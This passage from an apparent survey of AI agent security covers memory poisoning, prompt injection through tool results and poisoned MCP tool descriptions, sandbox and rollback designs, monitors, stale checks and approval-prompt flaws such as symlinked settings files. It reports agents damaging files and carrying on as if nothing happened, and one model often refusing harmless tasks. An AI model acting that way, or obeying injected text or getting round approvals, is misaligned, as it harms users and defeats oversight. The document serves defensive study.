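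The way an agent loads its memory also seems to matter. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares OpenClaw with another agent, Hermes, which was more vulnerable to every class of attack tested. Hermes has looser rules about what to save, and it automatically adds its saved memory to the system prompt at the start of each session. These features are a plausible explanation, because a malicious note that is loaded automatically could affect every session. But the two agents differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that these features caused the difference.

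An attacker can rely less on a stored note than on a settings file, because a model may ignore the note but an editor applies its settings. But notes are harder to protect, because they have no fixed format and a harmful one can look like an ordinary preference. A harness can limit the damage by keeping separate memories for separate projects, recording the source of each note, and asking the user before it saves anything derived from a web page or a stranger's file. These measures make the memory less useful, because the agent forgets things between projects or interrupts the user more often. Anthropic expects classifiers that screen saved material at the start of a session to become more common, but they will miss some harmful notes.

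### One settings file under four designs

In the earlier example, an agent changes an editor's settings file so that the editor will start a different program. Whether anyone can catch the change in time depends on how the sandbox and the host share the project.

| Design | What happens to the edit | Where someone can catch it | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live shared folder | It reaches the host immediately | At the write, if a rule protects the file, or when the editor asks before starting the program | Nothing |
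| Read-only mount | The kernel refuses it | At the write | The agent cannot edit the project in place |
| Copy in, reviewed copy out | It stays in the agent's copy | During the review, before the host's files change | Immediate results, and time spent on the review |
| Snapshots with rollback | It takes effect, but the old version survives | Whenever someone notices, ideally before the editor reads the file | Storage, and any good work done after the snapshot |

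A live shared folder is popular because the developer sees every edit as it happens. Some products offer intermediate options. Local Cowork, for example, can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last option would prevent the agent from deleting the settings file but not from changing it.

A read-only mount suits an agent that answers questions about a project, but an agent that writes code also needs somewhere to put its changes. *Steerability via constraints* (2026) describes a sandbox that mounts the host's Git repository read-only. The agent works in its own copy, and at the end of the day a person manually fetches its commits into separate branches on the host. The developer can then look for the edited settings file before merging. Fetched commits can include ordinary project files, including many editor settings, but not Git's own local settings,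 so this design prevents the agent from changing the host's Git settings even if nobody reviews the commits.

Ark, the research prototype in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), also works on a temporary copy. It shows the user each proposed patch and the test command, and waits for approval before applying the patch even to the copy. The user would see the change to the settings file if the model proposed it in a patch, but the patch would not show a change that a test program made as a side effect. A harness that copies work back to the host should therefore compare the whole folder with the original instead of relying on the patches.

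The review helps only if the reviewer recognizes that the file can start a program, and one changed line is easy to miss among hundreds. The harness could list such files first and leave them out of the copy unless the user selects them individually. This list may be incomplete too, but a person still sees the other changes before they reach the host.

### Holding changes until the user accepts them

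YoloFS is a Linux file system that holds back an agent's changes without first copying the whole project. Its designers began by studying how agents misuse files, using 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 that covered 13 harnesses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* classes 158 of the reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated effect.

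Of the incidents and attacks, 42% involved harm outside the project folder. In 40% of those where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover what was lost. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time. People tend to publish reports when something has gone badly, so these figures do not show how often agents misuse files. In several reports, agents made the kind of edit in the example, changing an editor's security settings inside a project they had permission to edit.

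YoloFS sits between the agent and the real disk. When the agent edits the settings file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store and redirects the agent's access to the file's path there. The agent then reads the edited version, while the host's editor still opens the original. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews the combined changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them; the agent cannot commit them itself.

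Undoing a change does not help once an agent has read a secret, so YoloFS applies rules to reads as well. By default, it prompts the user before the agent reads anything in the user's home directory. The user can answer once or set a rule for that path, which applies to every command that touches it.

Git offers some of the same features, but it keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. It also skips files the developer has told it to ignore, which often include those containing passwords.

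The researchers tested Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the eleventh. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes, but they stayed in the separate store, where the user could still reject them.

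Two of those three tasks involved configuration files. In one, an installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults. In the other, a tool meant to fix the configuration reset two settings files. Claude Code looked at the changes and judged them normal. The settings file in the example might well get past the agent in the same way, leaving the user's final review as the only check. The experiment used an automated program in place of a person, so it does not show how often users would notice such changes. The test projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and unexpected changes are easier to spot in a small project.

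YoloFS causes little disruption in routine use. Claude Code completed 99% of 112 simple file tasks with it and 98% without it, and needed the user an average of 0.4 times per task instead of 0.9. Reading and writing large files was within 2% of the speed of an ordinary file system. The main inconvenience is the delay before changes reach the host. For example, a live preview of a website running outside YoloFS will keep showing the old version until the commit.

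### Rolling back files and running programs together

Restoring a file does not affect a program that has already loaded it. If a test server inside the sandbox has read the edited settings, it will keep using them after someone restores the old file. Restoring only the program can also cause problems, because it may expect files that have since changed. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox that always saves and restores files and running programs together.

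DeltaBox is meant for agents that try one approach, return to an earlier point and try another. Most sandboxes save a complete copy of their state each time, but in the coding tasks DeltaBox's developers measured, a step changed on average only about 0.005% of the stored files and 12.2% of the programs' memory. DeltaBox saves only these changes. For files, it freezes the current layer of edits and adds an empty layer on top, then rolls back by returning to an earlier set of layers. For programs, it keeps a frozen copy of the running process and starts a new process from that copy.

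The team compared DeltaBox with two sandboxes that take snapshots of a whole virtual machine, using the same kind of coding task.

| Sandbox | Time to save a checkpoint | Time to roll back |
|---|---|---|
| E2B, self-hosted | 1,072.0 ms | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

DeltaBox takes checkpoints while the model is generating its next step, so the agent does not have to wait for them. If DeltaBox has removed the frozen process from memory to save space, a rollback takes 9.29 milliseconds instead. These are the developers' own measurements, but the differences are large enough that a harness could reasonably take a checkpoint after almost every action, which would rarely be practical if each one took a second.

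DeltaBox can restore the settings file and the test server within a few milliseconds, but it cannot detect that the edit was harmful, so someone still has to notice. It also restores only what is inside the sandbox. If the project is in a live shared folder and the host's editor has already read the file, rollback will not stop the program the editor started. Rollback is much safer when the agent works on a private copy, because the host's editor cannot read an edit until someone has reviewed it and copied it out.

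## How can tool results inform a model without directing it?

An editor's settings file is dangerous because a program on the host treats its contents as instructions. A model can treat any text that way, including the results of its tool calls. When a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, the model has to read the error message and act on it, but it should not obey a command that a stranger has hidden in the message. The path from a tool back to the model is therefore an isolation boundary too. A sandbox does not protect this boundary, because the tool's output has to leave the sandbox to reach the model.

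### One window for everything

The harness gives the model the system instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results in a single sequence, all as the same kind of token. Markers show each message's role, but the model follows the ranking of roles only because it was trained to, and nothing outside the model enforces that ranking.

Pirch and colleagues compare the context window to the memory of a process. An operating system gives each process its own memory, so when a script runs several programs in a row, none of them can read another's memory. The programs exchange data only through explicit channels such as pipes and temporary files. In the four agents Pirch and colleagues studied, successive tools share one context. If a weather tool returns a forecast containing an injected instruction, the instruction is still in the context when the model writes the arguments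 for an email tool. The researchers suggest giving each tool call its own context, with explicit inputs and outputs and only the data the call needs. None of the four agents had a deliberate policy of this kind.

Shared memory and tool results are dangerous for different reasons. When programs share memory, one can change a value after another has checked it. A tool result stays the same once the harness has added it to the context, so the harness can scan exactly the text the model will read, but the model may still obey that text.

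A closer parallel is data execution prevention, which stops the processor from running instructions stored in areas of memory meant for data. Models have no such areas. The same sentence, "Send the invoices to the new address", is an instruction if the user typed it, but only information if it appears in an email that the user wants summarized. Pirch and colleagues note that current models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, and that defenses against prompt injection are not a robust boundary.

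### Descriptions that arrive before any call

A tool's description can influence the model before any tool has returned a result. *MCPSecBench* (2025) describes how a harness connects to each MCP server, requests a list of its tools, and makes that list available to the model. The server's developer writes the descriptions, and Jing and colleagues point out that they can change which tool the model prefers.

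In tool poisoning, a tool's description contains instructions that serve an attacker, such as an instruction to include private data in every request. Descriptions can also mislead a model by accident. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) gives the example of an email tool whose description includes an instruction to use another tool, `mark_email_as_handled`. If a different server offers a tool with that name, the model may call the wrong one.

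Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,899 open-source MCP servers for *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*. They reported general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and tool poisoning in 5.5%, but neither percentage is out of all 1,899 servers.

| Group | Servers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Everything collected | 1,899 | None; this was the starting list |
| Projects with at least ten stars on GitHub | 583 | A general code scanner found vulnerabilities in 42 (7.2%) |
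| Random sample that an MCP scanner could process | 73 | The scanner flagged possible tool poisoning in 5.5%, or four servers |

With four cases out of 73, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The scanner was also at an early stage, and it read only the tools' descriptions, not their code. It missed a server for Apple's Notes app that required access to the whole disk. The most common general vulnerability was a password or key left in the project's files, found in 3.6% of the 583 servers. The code scanner found no vulnerabilities in servers that companies maintained for their own products.

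Other counts suggest that poisoned descriptions are rarer. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* covers four public registries and about 31,000 tools, and its detector flagged only 18 servers for suspicious descriptions or other metadata. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 servers, describes their weaknesses as mundane and focuses more on servers that change while keeping the same name. The studies used different detectors and sets of servers, so nobody has a reliable overall rate.

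Even a low rate matters because a poisoned description can affect every session in which the harness loads it, whether or not the model calls the tool. The harness can reduce this exposure by loading only the tools a task needs. Someone should also review a new server's descriptions as carefully as its code.

### Separate contexts for separate apps

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applies the operating-system remedy directly by giving each third-party app its own context. It has a trusted hub and a separate process, called a "spoke", for each app. Each spoke has its own model and memory.

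Suppose the user asks the system to email a file from a cloud drive.

1. The hub's planner, which is a model, reads the request and the app descriptions. It picks the email app as the main app and the drive app as a helper.
2. With the user's permission, the hub starts the email spoke and passes it the request and the data it needs.
3. The email spoke's model works out that it needs a file. The spoke asks the hub for that function without knowing which apps the user has.
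4. The hub sends back the format for the request and the format of the expected reply.
5. The email spoke fills in the request. If the user agrees, the hub passes it to the drive spoke, and the reply comes back the same way.

Ordinary programs handle these messages, so injected text cannot persuade them to skip a check. They drop any message that does not match the declared format. The user has to approve free text, either each time or through a standing permission, because no automatic filter reliably recognizes malicious instructions.

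One test used two ride-sharing apps, one of which included an instruction for the model to add $10 to its rival's fare. The attack worked when both apps shared a context. In IsolateGPT, each app had its own model, which reported that app's fare, and a separate spoke with no app in it compared the two. The malicious app could still have misreported its own fare, but it could not change its rival's.

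Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks, using OpenAI's GPT-4 as the model. Of these, 20.2% succeeded on a comparison system without isolation. In IsolateGPT, an attack could succeed only if the user gave permission. IsolateGPT showed a permission request in 7.6% of the attacks, always with a warning that the request was unexpected. The experiment did not measure how many users would heed the warning. Claude Code users approve almost every prompt, which suggests that some would not.

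Isolation did not make the system less accurate. On tasks that needed several apps to work together, IsolateGPT and the comparison system both gave the right final answer 95% of the time. For 75.73% of queries, IsolateGPT took less than 30% longer.

The design does not protect an app from the text it reads. A malicious email can still take over the email spoke's model, because that model reads the email alongside its own instructions. The damage then stays within the email app unless the user approves a request to another app, but this containment helps little if all of the user's sensitive data is in their email.

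### A planner that never reads the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading within a single task. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, trace the idea to a proposal by Willison for splitting an agent into two models. CaMeL has three parts:

- The planner is a model that sees the user's request and the tool descriptions but never a tool result. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
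- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it. It has no tools.
- The interpreter is an ordinary program that runs the planner's code, calls the tools and keeps track of every value.

Suppose the user types "send the report to the address in Bob's email". A simplified version of the planner's program might look like this:

```
email   = latest_email(sender="Bob")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Which address does this give?",
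                                email, type=EmailAddress)
report  = open_file("report.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The planner writes all four lines before anything opens the email. The interpreter then runs them in order and attaches two tags to each value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one tag records the value's sources and the other records who may read it.

| Value | Sources | Readers |
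|---|---|---|
| `email` | Bob's message | The user and Bob |
| `address` | The quarantined model, working from Bob's message | The user and Bob |
| `report` | The user's files | The user and anyone with access to the file |

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the arguments and their tags and either allows or denies the call. For example, the policy for `send_email` might allow an attachment only if the recipient can already read it. If the email gives Bob's own address and Bob has access to the report, the interpreter sends the report.

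Suppose an attacker has added a sentence to the email that also asks for the user's invoices. The program has no step that opens or sends invoices, and the planner never sees the sentence. The quarantined model might follow it, but can only return an address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. If the plan has more than one branch, untrusted text can still determine which one runs.

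A better option for the attacker is to replace the address. The quarantined model then returns the attacker's address, which is of the right type, and the program runs as planned. Only the policy can now stop the report from going to the wrong person, and it does so here because the attacker is not one of the report's readers. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) points out more generally that a check depends on the information available where it runs. CaMeL's check has the address's history, whereas a filter that saw only the finished tool call could not tell where the address came from.

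*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) analyzes a similar case mathematically. A quarantined model extracts a recipient from an untrusted email, and the result stays marked as untrusted wherever the program uses it. The paper proves that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value still marked as trusted. In the example, an injected prompt can change the message's recipient but not its subject or body.

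The proof doesn't determine whether to send a report to an untrusted address. A policy that always refused would block the user's request, because the user asked for an address from an email. The policy in the example would also block the request if Bob had given the address of an accountant without access to the file. The harness could then ask the user, who would at least see the actual address.

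CaMeL also treats tool descriptions as trusted. The planner reads them when it writes the program, so a poisoned description could add a step to the plan. IsolateGPT has the same gap because its hub relies on vetted descriptions. Both designs still need someone to review each new tool.

### What a type leaves open

CaMeL and IsolateGPT both use typed results, meaning the harness accepts a reply only in a form it has specified in advance. A reply of a narrow type cannot contain an instruction, but an attacker who controls the source can still choose a harmful value.

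| Type of result | What an attacker can still choose |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | The wrong answer |
| Number | A false amount, such as an inflated price |
| Email address | An address that the attacker owns |
| URL | A page on a site that the attacker runs |
| Free text | Anything, including instructions to the next model that reads it |

Wu and colleagues suggest that spokes might accept dates, whole numbers and URLs without asking the user. This is reasonable for dates and most numbers but seems too permissive for URLs, because requesting a web page can send private data to whoever runs the site.

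A harness can often use a narrower type than the obvious one. For example, it could have the quarantined model choose from the user's contacts instead of accepting any email address. An attacker could then redirect the report only to one of those contacts. But the agent could not write to a new person without asking the user.

Free text is the hardest kind of tool result to restrict, and many tasks need it. If the user wants a summary of a web page, the agent has to produce text that depends on the page. The interpreter can show the summary to the user without passing it to a planner. The summary may be false or misleading, but it cannot start a tool call unless another model treats it as a request.

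### Agents that instruct other agents

Text does reach another model when one agent delegates work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. An orchestrator took the user's request and instructed a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the job applicants, and the researchers planted an instruction in the database.

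The orchestrator's planner never received the planted text, but its program inserted the summary containing that text into the sentence it sent to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole sentence as a request from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data became trusted when it passed from one agent to the next.

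They also prove that the problem is general, assuming that users can ask an agent to pass the result of one call into another. The proof covers any system with at least two agents in a hierarchy and one tool that returns untrusted data. If the agent with that tool has another agent below it, some request will make it put the data into its instructions to that agent. If it has an agent above it, it can return the data to that agent, which can then put the data into its next instruction. Either way, some request breaks control-flow integrity, even though each agent preserves it individually.

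Their fix, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries a plain-language instruction, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. The other carries values with their tags. The receiving agent's planner can write code that uses these values but cannot read them.

The test used a version of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. It has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, chat and travel, and 35 goals for attackers. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents involved boundary laundering.

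These tests show how well the design prevents attackers from adding actions. They provide little evidence about how well it catches harmful values, because none of them used the security policies meant to do that.

### The cost in usefulness and effort

According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, but *Kairos* (2026) reports that it completed fewer than half of the tasks when no attack was present. The choice of model may explain some of the difference. The Kairos test used GPT-4.1, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's performance fell much more with CaMeL than the strongest models' did. Documentation also matters because the planner has to write code to handle a tool's result without seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of the result's format to every tool.

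On a second benchmark of professional tasks for a team of agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the success rate of those two by another 0.85 points. Better models seem to write better plans, so the loss will probably keep shrinking.

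Other recent designs give up less. Progent enforces rules on an agent's tool calls, and Kairos enforces security at the boundary between the agent and the system. The figures below compare each design with an undefended agent. The rows come from different tests, so small differences between them mean little.

| Design | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
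| Multi-CaMeL | Average of five | 12.9% to 0.0% | About 25 points lower, on the professional tasks |
| Progent | GPT-4o | 39.9% to 1.0% | 79.4% to 76.3% |
| Kairos | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% to 2.7% | 82.7% to 85.1% |

Kairos has the best balance of the three for an agent that must stay useful, but it did less well on more open-ended tasks, where the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Multi-CaMeL is the better choice when even a rare hijacking would be unacceptable.

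Some tasks do not fit CaMeL, however good the planner is. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies these as tasks whose steps are set out in untrusted data. "Do what Bob asks in his email" is one, because no planner can choose the actions without reading the email. Debugging fits nearly as badly, because the planner could send the error message to the quarantined model and ask for a patch, but could not read the error itself and decide to investigate another file. The patch would also be untrusted code, so the agent would still need a sandbox to run it.

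*SPA* (2026) extends planning in advance to agents that keep data between requests. It reports how often a run stops before the plan starts, commonly because the information-flow rules reject the plan or a planned step does not match any real tool. Developers should measure this rate in their own systems, since users may switch off a defense that keeps refusing ordinary work.

Someone also has to write the policies, and a strict policy can block legitimate actions. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that authorizes an agent's actions from a separate machine. In a small banking test, a strict list of approved payees cut the share of completed tasks from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. A looser list would have allowed that payment, but it might also have allowed an attacker's.

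Software can do some of this work. Rashidi describes AgentBound, which automatically derives permissions for MCP servers from their source code. This can show that a calendar server doesn't need to read the user's files, but not whether this user wants this report sent to Bob's accountant.

### Models trained to resist

Developers can also train the model to ignore instructions in tool results. This needs no planner or policies, and the agent can still change its approach as it reads. The strongest models have become quite good at ignoring such instructions. Each attack rate in the following results from Peters-Gill and colleagues comes from 949 attempts.

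| Model | Tasks completed, no attack or CaMeL | Successful attacks, no CaMeL | Successful attacks, CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A model can have a low attack rate without being resistant. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed so few ordinary tasks that it may also have been unable to carry out the attackers' instructions. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because they resembled a security test. GPT-5.5 has the most impressive result, since it completed the most tasks and resisted every attack.

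On this benchmark, CaMeL made GPT-5.5 less useful without making it measurably safer. The reason to use CaMeL with such a model is to protect against attacks that the benchmark does not include. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the zero result as evidence of general resistance, citing large-scale tests in which attackers who adapted to their targets had some success against every leading model. CaMeL's control-flow guarantee does not depend on the model recognizing an attack, so a cleverer injection does not weaken it.

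The aiAuthZ study also found no successful attacks on two recent models, Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 20 attempts on each. With spotlighting, a prompt-based defense that marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, two attacks succeeded on one of the models, though the sample is too small to show that spotlighting was the cause.

A model that resists an injection may still fail to finish the user's task. With an attack present and no added defense, Gemini 3 Flash completed 60% of the users' tasks in that study and Fable 5 completed none. An attacker who only wants to stop the agent from working might therefore succeed just by putting text where the agent will read it. This is a case of what Saltzer and Schroeder called denial of use.

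The more practical approach depends on the task. Paying invoices or sending reports involves a few predictable steps and serious consequences, so planning before reading is worth some lost flexibility. A coding agent has to read before it can plan, so a resistant model in a tight sandbox, with few credentials and little network access, is more realistic.

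## How can a monitor or approver judge the action that actually runs?

Even a model that resists injected instructions makes mistakes, so many agent systems have a monitor or a person check actions before they run. The check helps only if the system then runs the action they judged. The action that runs can be different because a file name may point to another file, a web page may change while the model is working, or a script may do something that isn't visible in the command that runs it.

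### What a monitor must guarantee

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a resource. Anderson set three requirements for building one:

- The system must invoke it on every access, with no way around it.
- The programs it checks must not be able to tamper with it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

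The first requirement is close to complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder described three years later. A monitor that receives records only after an action has run can raise an alarm but cannot block the action, so it is not a reference monitor. A language model that judges actions does not meet the third requirement, because nobody can test it on every possible input. It can still be a useful monitor, but enforcing firm limits requires a simpler check.

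### Four places for the monitor

An agent that pays a company's invoices might run a script to read them and then call a payment tool. Its monitor could be in the harness, inside the sandbox, on the host, or at the network edge, where traffic leaves the machine or the company's network.

| Place | What it can observe | What it misses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user's request and each tool call with its arguments | What a script does after it starts | Programs can act without going through the harness |
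| Inside the sandbox | Processes, files, and data before encryption | The user's request, and tools that run elsewhere | Code that takes over the sandbox can disable it |
| Host | A container's system calls, or a virtual machine's disk and network activity | The purpose of an action | The host kernel is too large to verify completely |
| Network edge | Destinations, timing and volume, plus contents if it can decrypt them | Local changes, such as deleted files | It covers only traffic that has no other way out |

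*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to charge $500 when its limit is $100 per payment. A sandbox that allows traffic to the payment service lets the charge through, because its rules cover network addresses and not spending limits. The harness has the payment as a structured request, with a recipient and an amount, alongside the user's instruction. A check in the harness can therefore compare the amount with the limit.

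The harness, however, has only the command that starts the script. If the script deletes half the invoices, a monitor in the harness has no record of the deletion. The harness also cannot check what a third-party tool server does on its own, so a monitor in the harness does not meet Anderson's first requirement for everything on the machine.

A monitor inside the sandbox could observe the deletion, but it runs alongside the code it checks. Code that gains administrator rights in the sandbox could stop the monitor or feed it false data. A monitor placed there is therefore good for diagnosing accidental errors but not for stopping hostile code.

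A monitor on the host is much harder to tamper with than one inside the sandbox, but stronger isolation can leave it with less information. If a script in a container deletes a file, the monitor can record the file's name, but if the script runs in a microVM, which isolates it more strongly, the host handles only numbered disk blocks.

At the network edge, it is hard to tell what a request means. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, which restricts browser agents by checking their web requests, on the grounds that any lasting change to a website has to reach its server in a request. For this to work, someone has to map each site's requests to meaningful actions, such as placing an order. According to Uchibeke, ceLLMate added 7–15% to response times and blocked all 12 injection attacks in one test, though that is a small number of attacks.

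A monitor on another machine can also hold the credentials for the services the agent uses. In the *aiAuthZ* design, the agent's machine has no secrets, and a separate gateway supplies credentials only for calls it has authorized. Even an agent that takes over its own harness therefore cannot use those services without going through the gateway. The gateway also verifies who sent each message, so an attacker cannot gain extra permissions by pretending to be someone else.

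The invoice agent needs more than one of these. A check in the harness or a gateway can enforce spending limits, the host can limit which files the script can delete, and a proxy at the network edge can stop the script from sending the invoices elsewhere.

### Checks that go stale while the model works

Watson's attacks on system-call wrappers exploited gaps of a few microseconds between check and use. Agents commonly leave gaps of seconds, because the model has to process the result of one tool call before it writes the next.

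*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark of 66 AgentDojo tasks that each need at least two tool calls. It labels 56 of them as potentially vulnerable because a later call relies on something an earlier call read, such as a calendar entry, that could have changed in the meantime.

They tried three defenses with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

- Prompt rewriting changes the user's request to discourage plans that check something first and act on it later. It reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
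- State monitoring looks for pairs of tools that GPT-4o has labeled as risky from their descriptions. It detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
- Tool fusing combines a risky pair into one tool, so the model does not have to generate anything between the two calls. In the chat tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

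With all three defenses, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a difference of about three, which could easily be chance. The 95% reduction in the gap between check and action is more convincing. A shorter gap makes accidental changes less likely to matter, but it gives little protection against an attacker who can time a change, since 0.08 seconds is still thousands of times longer than the gaps Watson exploited. To remove the race, the service has to check and act in one operation, for example by booking a meeting room only if it is still free.

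Browser agents have the same problem with web pages. In *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built for the study and five real websites. They looked at three kinds of change:

- The layout changes, as when an advertisement appears over the button the agent is about to click.
- The data changes, as when a price rises above the user's limit.
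- Something expires, such as a one-time login code.

All ten agents failed on at least one kind, and most failed on all three. Agents that clicked at screen coordinates failed when the layout changed, because the same position now held something else. Agents that identified a button by its place in the page's structure often avoided this mistake, but that did not help when the button stayed the same and the price beside it changed.

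Jiang and colleagues' repair tracks changes to the page's structure, text and layout while the model chooses its next action. Just before the action runs, a program checks for relevant changes. If it finds one, it cancels the action and alerts the user. This shortens the gap from seconds to roughly a tenth of a second but doesn't close it. Pages that update constantly could also cause many needless cancellations.

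In one of the study's tasks, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs $600 or less, but the price rises from $500 to $700 before the agent clicks. Checking the page again catches this change if the page has already updated. It is safer to include a maximum price in the order, if the shop allows it, because the shop's server can then apply the limit at the moment of sale.

### Permissions and tools that outlast their approval

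An agent may also need a file for one step of a task but keep access to it for hours afterwards. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes this problem and presents PORTICO as a way to end each permission when its purpose ends.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to two files of a program:

1. At the start, the agent can use the first file, its tests and the command that runs them.
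2. It asks for the second file. The task's written contract lists that file as available on request, so PORTICO issues temporary handles for reading and editing it.
3. The agent edits the file and the tests pass. PORTICO then withdraws the handles.
4. If the agent tries to use an old handle, PORTICO rejects it. The file's name may still be in the model's context, but the name alone gives no access.

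The agent also asks for packaging notes, which are not in the contract, and PORTICO refuses every time. The model's explanation of why it needs something never counts as permission.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same permissions but did not withdraw them. The two performed equally well until the permissions should have ended. After that, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other version allowed all ten. The test confirms that revocation works as intended, but it does not measure how often agents would misuse old permissions in ordinary work.

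PORTICO depends on a good contract and on a catalog that correctly describes what each tool call can affect. Writing such a catalog is feasible for a tool that reads one file but very difficult for a shell. If several calls run at once, PORTICO also has to recheck a call's handle immediately before the call takes effect. Otherwise, a call that passed the check just before its permission ended could still run afterwards.

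This problem is more pressing for agents that run continuously, because they have no session end when permissions would reset. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 72 of the 435 works it covered dealt with what agents are authorized to do. According to the survey, an agent can keep a permission long after the user's consent has lapsed, and there is usually no mechanism to detect this.

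A tool can change after a user has approved it. For example, a user might approve an MCP server that looks up the weather, and its developer, or someone who has taken over the developer's account, might later publish a version that also reads files. If the harness stored the approval under the server's name, the approval will also apply to the new version. This kind of change under an unchanged name was a concern in the earlier census of MCP servers.

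The harness can instead store a cryptographic hash (a short value that changes if the data changes) of the tool's description and program, and ask for approval again if either differs. This works for programs on the user's machine, but a server run by another company can change its code without changing anything the harness can inspect. The user therefore has to limit what the server receives and what its credentials allow.

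### Approvals that cover the wrong action

In July 2026 the security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, which describes a flaw in the approval prompts of coding assistants. In the projects it describes, a file that looks like ordinary settings is a symbolic link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. The assistant asked for permission to edit the settings file, but the edit changed the sensitive one. Wiz found variations of this flaw in six products: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf.

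In Claude Code, the model's reasoning correctly identified the real file, but the approval prompt did not name it because the harness had built the prompt from the path in the tool call without checking where that path led. Windsurf and Amazon Q changed the file before the user could answer, so their buttons could only undo the edit, and Augment showed no prompt.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the report but had not released fixes when Wiz published. Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model, because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Anthropic later told Wiz that version 2.1.32, released on February 5, nine days before Wiz's report, had added a warning about such links. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile. Both companies agree that current versions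 give a warning.

Anthropic's argument is somewhat persuasive for the first decision, since no tool can make every folder safe to trust. It's weaker for the second. A user who approves an edit to one file has not agreed to change another, and nothing in the prompt indicated that another file would change. The Hacker News reports that another company, Adversa AI, had published the same pattern in May, also in six coding agents, which suggests a common design mistake.

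To fix this, the harness should resolve the path before asking the user, show the real destination, and warn clearly if it is outside the project. It must also write nothing until the user answers. Another program could still change the link while the user is reading the prompt, so the harness should open the file before showing the prompt and later write through the same handle.

Approval can also come too late. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes the cause of CVE-2025-59536, one of the Claude Code flaws mentioned earlier. When a user opened a project, Claude Code asked whether to trust it. But the project's own settings could mark its MCP servers as approved, and Claude Code started those servers before the user answered.

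Anthropic fixed this in September 2025 by making project servers wait for the user's approval regardless of the project's settings. The GCVE (2025) vulnerability record lists version 1.0.111 as the first with the fix. In general, a component awaiting approval must not be able to influence whether or when the approval happens.

Donenfeld and Vanunu also found that an earlier version of the trust prompt could mislead users about what they were agreeing to. It referred to running files with the user's permission, which suggested that Claude Code would ask again before running any. Instead, once the user accepted, the project's hooks ran without another prompt. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

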